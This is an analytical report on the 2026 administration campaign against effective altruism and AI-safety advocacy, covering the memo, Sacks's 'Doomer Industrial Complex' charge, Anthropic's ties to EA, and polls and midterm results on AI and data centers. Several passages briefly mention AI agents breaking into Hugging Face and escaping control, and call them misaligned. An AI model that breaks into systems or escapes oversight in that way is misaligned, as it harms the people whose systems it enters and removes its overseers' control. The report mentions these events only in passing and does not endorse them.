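While Trump was calling the danger from AI a hoax, his officials were blaming effective altruists for spreading fear of it. The Pentagon's technology office posted a picture on X of Trump with a raised fist, captioned "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, who runs the office as under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that EA and the push for AI safety come from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Scribner reported both attacks on September 15. He also reported David Sacks's complaint that organizations linked to EA form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations would handicap the United States.

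Another post, on September 16, was captioned "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country," according to *P(doom)*, an opinion piece for a London student newspaper (Mathur, 2026). A day later, Gold (2026) described an organized effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*.

The fullest version of the charge was a memo that began circulating in the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. Some later reports called it "a White House memo", which is a little misleading because it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. The adviser argued that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and "possible machine minds over Americans".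 The adviser also named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the EA network, and called their ties to it "the Anthropic knot". The memo also covers abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, though it does not directly connect Dario Amodei with any of them.

Conservative media took up the criticism of EA. The New York Post called it a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel", according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a November report by the news agency AFP. Atwell (2026) was still attacking the movement's ethics on December 6 in *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism*, a column for the conservative site Townhall.

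### Whether Trump named the movement himself

Several accounts give the impression that Trump attacked EA by name, but neither Futrelle nor Scribner quotes him doing so. In the subheading of Futrelle's article, the president decries the "techbro creed", but the officials Futrelle quotes on EA are Hegseth, Michael and Sacks. His quotations from Trump are about hoaxes and a conspiracy against data centers. Scribner's headline calls EA "Trump's new AI bogeyman", but the Trump remark he quotes is about robots taking over.

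Some effective altruists made the same assumption. In the EA Forum discussion *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, a user named Geoffrey wrote that thousands of influential people were repeating a message from the president that EA is "un-American". Another user asked whether Trump himself had shared the "Americanism" slogan, and nobody produced a post showing that he had.

In his own posts of September 14, Trump blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" and unnamed "Traitors". His officials attacked EA by name, using his picture, but there is no good evidence that he named it himself. The distinction matters little politically, because a president answers for what his Pentagon publishes and the adviser wrote the memo with Trump in mind. But it suggests that the theory about EA came from the people around him.

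### The origin of the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks was using the phrase by November 2025, when he argued in an X post that EA billionaires had paid for the American public's distrust of AI with "propaganda money". Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups working on existential risk from AI and traced much of their money to a few donors.

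The idea predates the post. At the end of May 2025, Sacks and his co-hosts discussed Weiss-Blatt's map on their podcast, All-In, in an episode titled *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*. She called it the "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex", and Sacks later used a shorter, ruder version. Both labels allude to President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a "military-industrial complex", a set of institutions that gain from a threat and so have a reason to exaggerate it.

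On the podcast, Sacks was more careful than Trump would be sixteen months later. He called a superintelligence beyond human control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", but said people were hyping them beyond the evidence. To explain the hype, he pointed to connections among the people involved. Open Philanthropy had funded many of the groups on the map, and Holden Karnofsky, who had run it, was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, which had also hired powerful members of Biden's staff. Sacks thought all these people wanted "global AI governance", meaning international control of AI and the chips it runs on. As evidence, he cited similar policies Biden had pursued, including a worldwide licensing system for chip sales.

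Sacks said, "These are not coincidences," and he was right. People who share an unusual worry tend to fund, hire and sometimes marry one another. Sincere people form such ties too, so the ties alone cannot show that the worry is a pretext. The charge made in September 2026 combines several claims that need separate evidence, and some are much better supported than others.

### What EA money paid for

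EA money did build a large part of the AI safety movement. Besides Dustin Moskovitz, the main donors Weiss-Blatt identifies are Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Effective altruists are more likely to boast about this than deny it. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP met at an EA conference in New York in October, said that without "those pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously even now.

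Critics cite sums that sound enormous but measure different things. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* gives a total for six grantmakers in one year, whereas Weiss-Blatt adds up spending on AI risk over many years. The AI industry also has political money. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes Leading the Future, a political action committee that defends AI's growth as necessary for competing with China.

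| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| EA donors' spending on AI risk over the years, by Weiss-Blatt's count | More than $1 billion (Roytburg) or $1.6 billion (All-In) |
| What six EA-aligned grantmakers deployed in 2025 (Compact) | $1.25 billion |
| Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety in 2025 | $351 million |
| Leading the Future's political effort (Semafor) | $100 million |
| Private investment in AI in the United States, according to Stanford's AI Index | $285.9 billion |

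Sacks claimed that EA had paid for research and advocacy and, more boldly, that the money had turned Americans against AI. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. But China and the United States differ in many other ways, including censorship and recent economic growth, and he didn't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of EA's grants. A billion dollars is also only about $3 per American over several years, and much of it went to technical research that the public never sees.

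Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people's worries, about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, are "not the ones the billionaires talk about". This is a serious problem for Sacks's claim that EA bought American opinion. If it had, Americans should have been worrying mainly about extinction, but in 2025 they mostly had other complaints.

Political spending can also backfire. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind a state AI safety bill, who was far behind in a crowded congressional primary. Semafor reported that the attack boosted his campaign.

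### Who runs Anthropic

The Amodeis' denials that they are effective altruists are weak evidence about whether Anthropic follows the movement. Neither rejecting the label nor signing the movement's pledge determines how a founder's company acts.

A better test is whether effective altruists can make Anthropic do something it otherwise would not do. The best evidence that they can is a vote on who sits on the company's board, which is a more substantial connection than a marriage. It does not appear in the quoted parts of the memo. In 2023 Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company but would eventually choose a majority of its directors. One of the first five trustees was Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's main support organization.

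Still, one trustee out of five can't control the trust, and the trust only chooses directors. EA donors no longer provide much of Anthropic's money. Effective altruists also want incompatible things from the company. Some want it to stop training frontier models, others work there, and Jaan Tallinn owns part of it.

Tallinn's motive is hard to infer from his investment in Anthropic, because either fear or the hope of profit could explain it. In September he told people at the UN General Assembly that he was "completely terrified" of the industry's direction, while he stood to gain perhaps billions of dollars from Anthropic's listing. Mathur quotes his defense: "I'm investing because I'm terrified AI will kill us all." Mathur is inclined to believe him but suspects that EA's allies support a regulator partly because they expect to have a say in it.

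Anthropic's actions look like a compromise between safety and business. It built some of the world's most capable models, sold them to the Pentagon and did not call for a slowdown until September 2026. EA has influenced the company through its people and early funding, but the evidence falls well short of showing that EA directs it.

### Who was behind the September warnings

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the most detailed case that the warnings were an EA operation. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon already belonged to an organized group of AI doomers before he joined OpenAI, and that he timed his resignation with the group's help as part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy". Goertzel rejects the idea that Coxon was an ordinary programmer frightened by his own work.

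Coxon certainly did some planning, since he gave the story to the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted it. If Goertzel is right about Coxon's past, the popular version of the story was misleading and readers deserved to know. But Goertzel concedes that Coxon is a gifted mathematician and that his fear "seems heartfelt". Someone who worried about AI before taking the job can still accurately report what his colleagues say about it, and three of Coxon's colleagues publicly confirmed his account.

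Other warnings that month also had EA connections. Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, had worked at MIRI, which Open Philanthropy funded. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose ideas helped inspire EA, wrote that effective altruists "have inspired leaders at AI labs" to call for a slowdown, which appeared to support Sacks's argument.

However, many people don't fit the theory. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave his warning on September 6 and has no known role in EA. Sam Altman lost his job for five days in 2023 after a board vote that included two directors with EA ties, so he has little reason to help the movement. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did more than any essay to make the warnings believable, and no donor arranged it.

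Plenty of prominent people outside the labs have warned about AI without belonging to the movement:

- Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that made modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers.
- Ted Cruz, a conservative Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell".
- Bernie Sanders, a socialist who wants to pause AI development, has spent his career attacking billionaires of the kind who fund EA.
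- Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence.

Alan Turing predicted that machines would take control 58 years before EA began.

A determined critic can connect almost anyone to EA by counting grants. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who fear losing control of AI, have both led research groups that took Open Philanthropy's money. But OpenAI took $30 million from the same source, and nobody at the Pentagon calls OpenAI an EA front. A grant shows that the funder liked the work, but it shows that the funder dictated the conclusions only if the recipient would have said something else without the money. Bengio and Russell are eminent enough to find other funders.

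### Whether the movement is left-wing

The administration is right about the members' own politics. In the 2024 survey, people on the left outnumbered people on the right by more than fifteen to one. Forlini notes that some members have advocated open borders, which she presents as something opponents can readily use against them. On the EA Forum in September, one user called MAGA "basically the antithesis" of everything EA stands for. Geoffrey, a self-described political conservative and effective altruist, replied that this was "outrageously partisan" and the kind of remark that drives conservatives away.

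Some of the movement's political money has also gone to Democrats. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) describes Carrick Flynn, a candidate for Congress in Oregon who had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections. A committee that Bankman-Fried funded spent $11 million supporting Flynn, who lost the Democratic primary. One constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". Bankman-Fried later said he had secretly given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats.

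EA's ideas are not clearly left-wing. The same magazine described the movement as "a conservative project" that concentrates decisions among a few technocrats. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, by Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, takes as its starting point that critics have widely attacked EA for its "conservative political implications". These critics have a point, because EA encourages rich people to give money away but seldom questions how they got it. Its advice to billionaires about their donations is little help to someone who wants to tax them out of existence.

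Effective altruists are therefore mostly left-leaning, and their movement relies on private wealth. That doesn't make the fear of losing control of AI a left-wing cause. Cruz shares it, and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, seems to as well, judging by his call for safety measures.

### Whether its aims harm the United States

The memo's complaint about "foreigners over citizens" is a crude version of a real philosophical objection. Compact makes the objection better, starting with a parent who loves a daughter's smile more than a stranger's. The magazine argues that our obligations, like our loves, belong to particular lives and places, whereas effective altruists hold that every sentient being has an equal claim on everyone else. Singer defends the opposite view in his best-known argument, which asks why someone who would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in a pond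 in front of them would not give up the same money to save a child far away.

Most people accept parts of both views, and the two conflict less in practice than they seem to. A father who gives 10% of his income to buy malaria nets still has 90% for his family, and because the money is his own, no American loses anything they were owed. But a government spends its citizens' money and has special duties to them. If effective altruists asked Washington to treat Americans and foreigners exactly alike, conservatives would have good reason to object.

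None of this supports the attack on AI safety, the cause at issue here. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, as Coxon thinks, the expected death toll includes about 34 million Americans. Even a nationalist who cares only about Americans has strong reason to prevent that, and to prevent an escaped AI from damaging American hospitals or banks.

Sacks can answer that the remedies harm the country. According to Futrelle, he has called global AI governance a "massive power grab by the bureaucratic state and globalist institutions". International limits on computing power could hurt the United States if it kept to them and China cheated, so opposing them is reasonable. But Amodei, whom the memo portrays as a builder of the EA network, wants to keep advanced American chips out of China. Concern about frontier models is also hard to call un-American, because officials in the same administration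 had shared it. In May 2026, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described officials who had all but sneered at AI safety a year earlier and were reconsidering because of a new frontier model.

### A convenient target

Some supporters of a slowdown were awkward targets for officials who wanted to discredit the idea. Elon Musk and Sam Altman had both backed it, and Altman had met Trump only days earlier. Another supporter, Geoffrey Hinton, has a Nobel Prize. Effective altruism was an easier target because most Americans had never heard of it, so the administration could introduce it in whatever terms it liked. The movement's most famous donor is in prison, and its members discuss whether shrimp are conscious. Forlini calls it "in some ways a textbook political target", since its members are mostly young, male and highly educated.

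Trump's allies also considered Amodei an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety, according to Curi and Caputo's sources. Months before the memo, some Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between him and Trump, and White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. Amodei and Trump were due to have dinner three days after that remark was published.

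A movement with no leader is also slow to defend itself. An industry association would have had a spokesperson on television the same evening.

All this makes the campaign look opportunistic, but it is fair to scrutinize EA. A few donors pay for much of the research that lawmakers rely on, and for some of the journalism about it. Most of their money could soon come from Anthropic's shareholders. People who want that much influence over laws should expect questions about who they are, who pays them and what they hope to gain.

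Humans First released a letter calling for careful regulation of AI, and the group's public face was Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter. In May, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether she had become the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had launched. The question was worth asking, because if a group presents itself as a conservative grassroots campaign, its origins matter to conservatives deciding whether to trust it. Sacks went further and shared a blog post entitled "Built to Deceive", calling the group a "censorship power play". This angered Geoffrey, a member of the group. He is both a conservative and an effective altruist, so an EA connection does not prove that a conservative's membership is fake.

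Fair scrutiny would also cover the other side, which has its own financial interests. The Democratic donor who told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe about AI is "crazy" had put money into an AI company. The Pentagon's posts named no grants. An inquiry that named grants and what they paid for, and treated the industry's spending the same way, would be useful to the public.

### How effective altruists answered

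The first organized answer to Sacks came in November 2025, before the Pentagon joined in. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI has "enormous potential" to speed up science and economic growth, that its risks are unprecedented, and that leaders of both parties share this view. Adelstein replied more bluntly that a risk is not imaginary just because some wealthy people believe in it. He mocked the word "cult", since by his figure the movement saves 50,000 lives a year.

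In September 2026 effective altruists disagreed about whether to respond to the attacks. Geoffrey called them the most serious public relations crisis in EA's history, worse than the FTX fraud, and asked whether the leaders of its organizations were "asleep at the wheel". Others on the forum thought that Trump would soon lose interest and that replies would only prolong the fight. A user named Bella shared data showing that traffic to Wikipedia's article on EA had risen less than during the OpenAI board crisis, and much less than after FTX collapsed.

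Checking page views was sensible, but they measure curiosity rather than hostility. Geoffrey doubted that people who had learned to despise EA from a meme would read an encyclopedia article about it. FTX was obviously worse in that customers lost money and a prominent effective altruist was guilty. But hostility from a party's voters can last a generation, longer than a scandal about one man's crimes.

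A member of CEA's staff told the forum that its communications team was taking the situation seriously. Another user estimated that CEA had spent only about 4% of its 2025 budget on communications and marketing, or $0.8 million to $0.9 million, and suggested raising this to $2 million or $3 million by spending less on events. Someone else wrote a "Declaration of Effective Americanism", which Geoffrey signed. One user suspected that some leaders were privately pleased, because being Trump's enemy might attract young people on the left. Geoffrey thought that would turn EA into "just another leftist activist movement". The survey figures suggest that EA already leans left.

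By November the organizations were speaking more openly. Robinson told AFP that EA's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them in good faith, and that he saw the attention as a chance to explain them. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, was glad that EA has no leader, even if it means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". AFP did not quote William MacAskill, the best known of the movement's founders.

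Robinson also argued that EA is not the same as AI safety, because global health had received much more money for many years. That is true, but the gap is narrowing. For 2026, Coefficient Giving planned about as much for AI safety as for the health programs that GiveWell recommends. Health may still be ahead once other donors are included, but it may not be for long if AI spending keeps growing at the same rate.

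The most combative reply was Singer's, which Jamil (2026) published on his newsletter on October 20 in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*. Singer wrote that donors following GiveWell's advice had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 per life. He contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, which he said had probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. He added that effective altruists had warned a decade earlier that AI might not do what people wanted, and that the escape of AI agents that summer had proved them right.

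This is a strong defense of the movement's character but a much weaker one of its views on AI, since people can be excellent at choosing malaria charities and still be mistaken about superintelligence. Singer also defined "misaligned" AI as AI with a propensity to want to destroy humanity, which makes the worry sound more far-fetched than it is. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were misaligned, but they didn't want to destroy anybody.

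### Critics who see EA as the industry's ally

Many of EA's harshest critics dislike Trump at least as much as they dislike effective altruists. Futrelle dismisses Sacks's claims as a conspiracy theory from "the fever swamps" of the American right, and thinks Trump mainly wanted to protect the stock market. He mocks the idea of "far-left" Silicon Valley billionaires and doubts that any exist. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in *The New Republic*, that the tech elite embraced EA because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. The administration, by contrast, accuses the movement of trying to hold AI companies back.

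The left's complaint has some merit, because earning to give lets an ambitious graduate see a very high salary as a moral achievement. But the complaint doesn't fully explain why the movement exists, since people who only wanted an excuse to keep their money could have found one that didn't involve giving away 10% of it.

In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues that effective altruists talk of extending moral concern to distant strangers, while their grants increasingly go to other effective altruists. He notes that Manifund, an EA fundraising body, hired Caroline Ellison, who had been convicted for her part in the FTX fraud. Funding insiders is a common way for charities to go wrong, though some of it is hard to avoid in a small field, because nearly everyone qualified to do AI safety research knows the people who fund it. But Coefficient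 Giving, the largest funder, has lately raised its spending on distant strangers as well as on AI safety.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who left effective altruism's circles and became one of its most persistent critics, agrees with the New York Post that the movement is a cult. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) appeared two days after the Pentagon's second post, and much of it is about hypocrisy. An organization that MacAskill co-founded spent about $18.5 million on a grand house near Oxford, while he told television audiences how much of his income he gave away. By GiveWell's estimates, that sum would have bought enough malaria nets to save more than 3,000 lives. The owners could resell the house, so the real cost was lower, but effective altruists came up with judging spending by the lives it could have saved, and they can't complain when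 critics judge them the same way.

The charge that effective altruism is a cult is weaker. Cults usually have a leader and punish dissent, but in September effective altruists disagreed on a public website about whether to answer the president's officials.

Torres is more worried that Anthropic's listing will pour "billions and billions" of dollars into the movement. That is plausible. When Anthropic was worth $380 billion, its founders' pledges came to about $38 billion. The company was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, and the same stakes would make the pledges worth about $175 billion at that valuation. The founders have not promised all of it to EA causes, and their stakes may have shrunk as the company issued new shares. But even a tenth of that amount would be more than four times what Coefficient Giving had given in total by March 2026.

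Torres and the administration both see Anthropic as an EA company, but they draw opposite conclusions. The administration says effective altruists want to cripple the AI industry, while Torres's calculation shows that the movement grows richer when the industry does well. If the pledges are as large as they look, a slowdown that hurt Anthropic's share price could cost EA more than it has ever received from a single grant.

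In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) bases his case on that conflict of interest. He argues that effective altruists are so entangled with AI companies, and so willing to let machines inherit the future, that humanists should lead the fight instead. In a related essay for the same publication, Dan Hendrycks warned that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to get it. Hendrycks takes the dangers of AI seriously himself and runs the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

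The memo's line about "possible machine minds over Americans" comes closest to this argument. Someone who believes that only the total amount of happiness matters, and that machines could be much happier than people, has no obvious reason to mind if machines replace us. It is unclear whether many people at AI companies believe this, and most effective altruists who work on AI safety say they are trying to keep humanity alive. Williams and Hendrycks want more restraint on AI companies, while the administration used its complaint to argue for less.

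Effective altruists inside the labs can reply to Williams that someone who worries about AI can do more good inside a lab than outside. Hubinger, for example, could confirm Coxon's account with authority because he worked at Anthropic. But Coxon had heard his colleagues use much the same reasoning to explain why they had to stay in the race, and he left.

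## Public opinion, Republican voters and the midterm elections

Most Americans were uneasy about AI before Trump called the danger a hoax, and they stayed uneasy afterward. NBC News had surveyed more than 7,000 adults by September 7, the day before Jacob Coxon resigned, according to KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026). Politico's online poll of 2,064 adults ran from September 13 to 15, while Trump was giving his first answers to Amodei, and had a margin of error of 2.2 points, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Two more national surveys followed. One was Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Associated Press and the research center NORC conducted the other, which Ortutay and Sanders described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence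 is developing too fast* (2026).

| Poll | Published | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | September 7 | Are you more worried or more excited about AI? | 70% more worried |
| NBC News | September 7 | Do you want a data center near you? | 69% against, including 57% of Republican voters |
| Politico | September 16 | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | 17% "almost certain", 20% significant, 26% moderate |
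| Quinnipiac | September 30 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| AP-NORC | October 8 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

### Why the figures differ

Politico found 63% worried about humanity's survival and Quinnipiac found 73%, but Politico asked people to judge the size of a risk, while Quinnipiac asked how they felt about something AI might do. People can be somewhat concerned about an event they consider unlikely.

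Neither result reliably shows the probabilities people have in mind. The 17% who thought it "almost certain" that AI will destroy humanity chose a far higher likelihood than Coxon and Evan Hubinger, whose estimates of around 10% alarmed the country. Many of them were probably expressing dread rather than making a forecast. They also weren't all thinking of loss of control. When Quinnipiac University asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

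Poll results on the speed of AI development depend on the options offered. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause because AI is already "good enough" and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose to slow down, while 30% chose to stop until someone can evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A poll that offers only pausing or continuing therefore understates support for a slowdown like Amodei's, which would let labs keep working.

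Trump's main objection to a slowdown was that China would win, but majorities still favored caution in polls that raised this risk. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 60% wanted to slow down for safety "even if that means China gets ahead of us". In December 2025, eight in ten voters told Fox News that they preferred careful development to a rapid advance that would keep America ahead of countries like China. Accepting this risk in a survey is easy, and support might fall if a Chinese lab actually took the lead.

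Polls on data centers vary in a similar way. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found 65% opposed to a local data center, slightly fewer than NBC did, but about a quarter of its 1,000 respondents chose a neutral option. Republicans opposed a local data center by 52% to 18%. The New York Times and Siena College asked 1,503 likely voters about building data centers to power AI, not about having one nearby, and 61% were opposed, including 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans (Stan, *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, 2026). Whether a poll finds that most Republicans oppose data centers therefore depends partly on whether it asks about a local one.

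In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of Politico's respondents thought that leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, and only 26% considered the warnings marketing. Someone can believe a company's warning and still not want the company to decide what to do about it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% said AI developers should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows them down.

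### Whether the administration's campaign backfired

On September 23, Forlini wrote in *Fortune* that anti-AI sentiment "seems to have grown" since the administration began its social media campaign against "doomerism" and effective altruism. Forlini's evidence was the 63% figure from Politico's poll. A single poll cannot show growth, and Politico's interviews ended on September 15, when the campaign had barely begun.

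Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after mid-September, as a test of Forlini's claim requires. In its September 30 release, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% thought the opposite, "little changed" from March. This is limited evidence against the claim because the question was about daily life rather than extinction. The six months between the polls also included the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, so even a large change would not have shown the effect of the administration's posts.

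Other polling series do not settle whether the campaign changed public opinion. In the UMass poll, the share of people who thought Trump was handling AI poorly rose seven points between March and September, to 57%, but the university published it on September 14, too early for the campaign to explain the rise. Boudreau (2026) reported in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* that opinion of AI had worsened dramatically since December, but most of that period also came before the campaign. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) repeats its questions about AI, but its June and July wave was too early to measure the campaign's effect.

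Similar questions from different pollsters also show no surge. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in October was 64%. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. Still, most of the public's hostility clearly predates the attacks on effective altruism, and there is no good evidence that those attacks increased or reduced it.

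### Trump and the divided right

On September 19 Trump again described the backlash against AI as a hoax by "Radical Left Dumocrats". In polls, many of his own voters were also worried about AI. In Politico's survey, 60% of people who had voted for him in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. Support for a pause was 44% among his voters and 58% among hers. Even among the strongest MAGA supporters in the UMass poll, 42% opposed a local data center and 25% supported one.

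Polling gives more support to the idea that fear of extinction is becoming a liberal cause. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Concern among conservatives barely changed despite three years of rapid progress in AI.

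The pace of AI development is a more promising issue for a bipartisan coalition. In a poll that ended on June 1, YouGov (2026) found that 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. People could give that answer simply because they fear losing their jobs. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the AP that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night.

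Several Republicans running for election distanced themselves from Trump on AI. Susan Collins, the senator from Maine, wanted to balance AI's promise against its risks. Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, went further and said that "we must slow down development of AI". Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, said that data center companies had dug their own grave. In Colorado, a political committee that Trump had helped fund attacked a Democrat for supporting data centers. Hashim and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that Trump's operatives knew opposing data centers was popular.

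Vance tried to bridge the gap by telling AI executives that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop, and should not come to the government asking for regulation. He thereby conceded that they might be building something dangerous, which Trump denied. But his position leads to the same policy as Trump's, because the government would still do nothing if the executives carried on.

The populist right distrusts AI companies more than it distrusts regulators. Steve Bannon urged Republicans to make AI a higher priority, and Amy Kremer's group Humans First wanted careful regulation. Some religious conservatives had objected earlier. In May 2025, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, evangelical pastors who had advised Trump, publicly urged him to heed warnings about AI and opposed building smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. These people's views can't easily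 be dismissed as Democratic partisanship, though none of them speaks for a majority of Republican voters.

### What the AI committees spent

Two networks of super PACs spent most of the AI-related money in the 2026 campaign. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. It is unrelated to the London firm of the same name that conducted Politico's poll.

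AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, put $50.7 million into primaries, and around two-fifths of that went to the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing the state legislator Alex Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target but did not get a candidate who shared its views.

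Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge's sources thought the networks had realized how unpopular AI was. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

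Anthropic's role deserves the same scrutiny as OpenAI's. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's network, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not use the money for elections. That condition restricts only Anthropic's own money. If a gift pays for a political group's research and lobbying, the group can spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

### Data centers in the midterms

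Democrats won control of Congress on November 3 (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). Candidates had talked about AI mostly in terms of electricity bills, water and tax breaks. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). That is nearly twice what the AI super PACs spent on congressional races.

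In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat the Republican senator Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline" and portrayed as Trump's puppet. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, more than they spent on any other competitive general election race. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted after accusing him of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires to attract an enormous data center. Cryptocurrency companies spent $64 million to stop Brown, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), so his victory was not a defeat for AI money. Democrats who took a hard line on data centers also ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*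 (2026).

The clearest evidence of public opinion came from local referendums on data centers. Opponents won 40 of 41, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. These places were not a random sample, because a town is more likely to hold a vote if residents are already angry about a data center. Even so, winning nearly every vote suggests that the opposition was broad.

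It is much harder to tell how many people chose a candidate because of AI. The available figures look contradictory:

- Over half of voters told exit pollsters that data centers were a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).
- In September, 16% named AI as a policy priority, more than double the share in December but far behind the cost of living, Boudreau reported.
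- Just before the election, 3% told NBC News that AI data centers were the country's most important issue.
- Afterward, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the things that had driven people's votes, at 1%.

A voter can name several issues as major factors but only one as the most important, so all four results can be right. Many people cared about data centers, but very few ranked them first. The issues also overlap. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that voters' chief complaint about data centers is that they may raise electricity prices, so some of the anger at AI shows up in surveys as anger about the cost of living.

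### Whether Trump's stance was "politically toxic"

Hashim and colleagues, who write for Transformer, argued on September 18 that Trump's position on AI was terrible politics as well as terrible policy and would eventually hurt him. Transformer's main funder also funds AI safety groups, but they conceded the main weakness in their case, that AI ranked only 22nd among voters' concerns.

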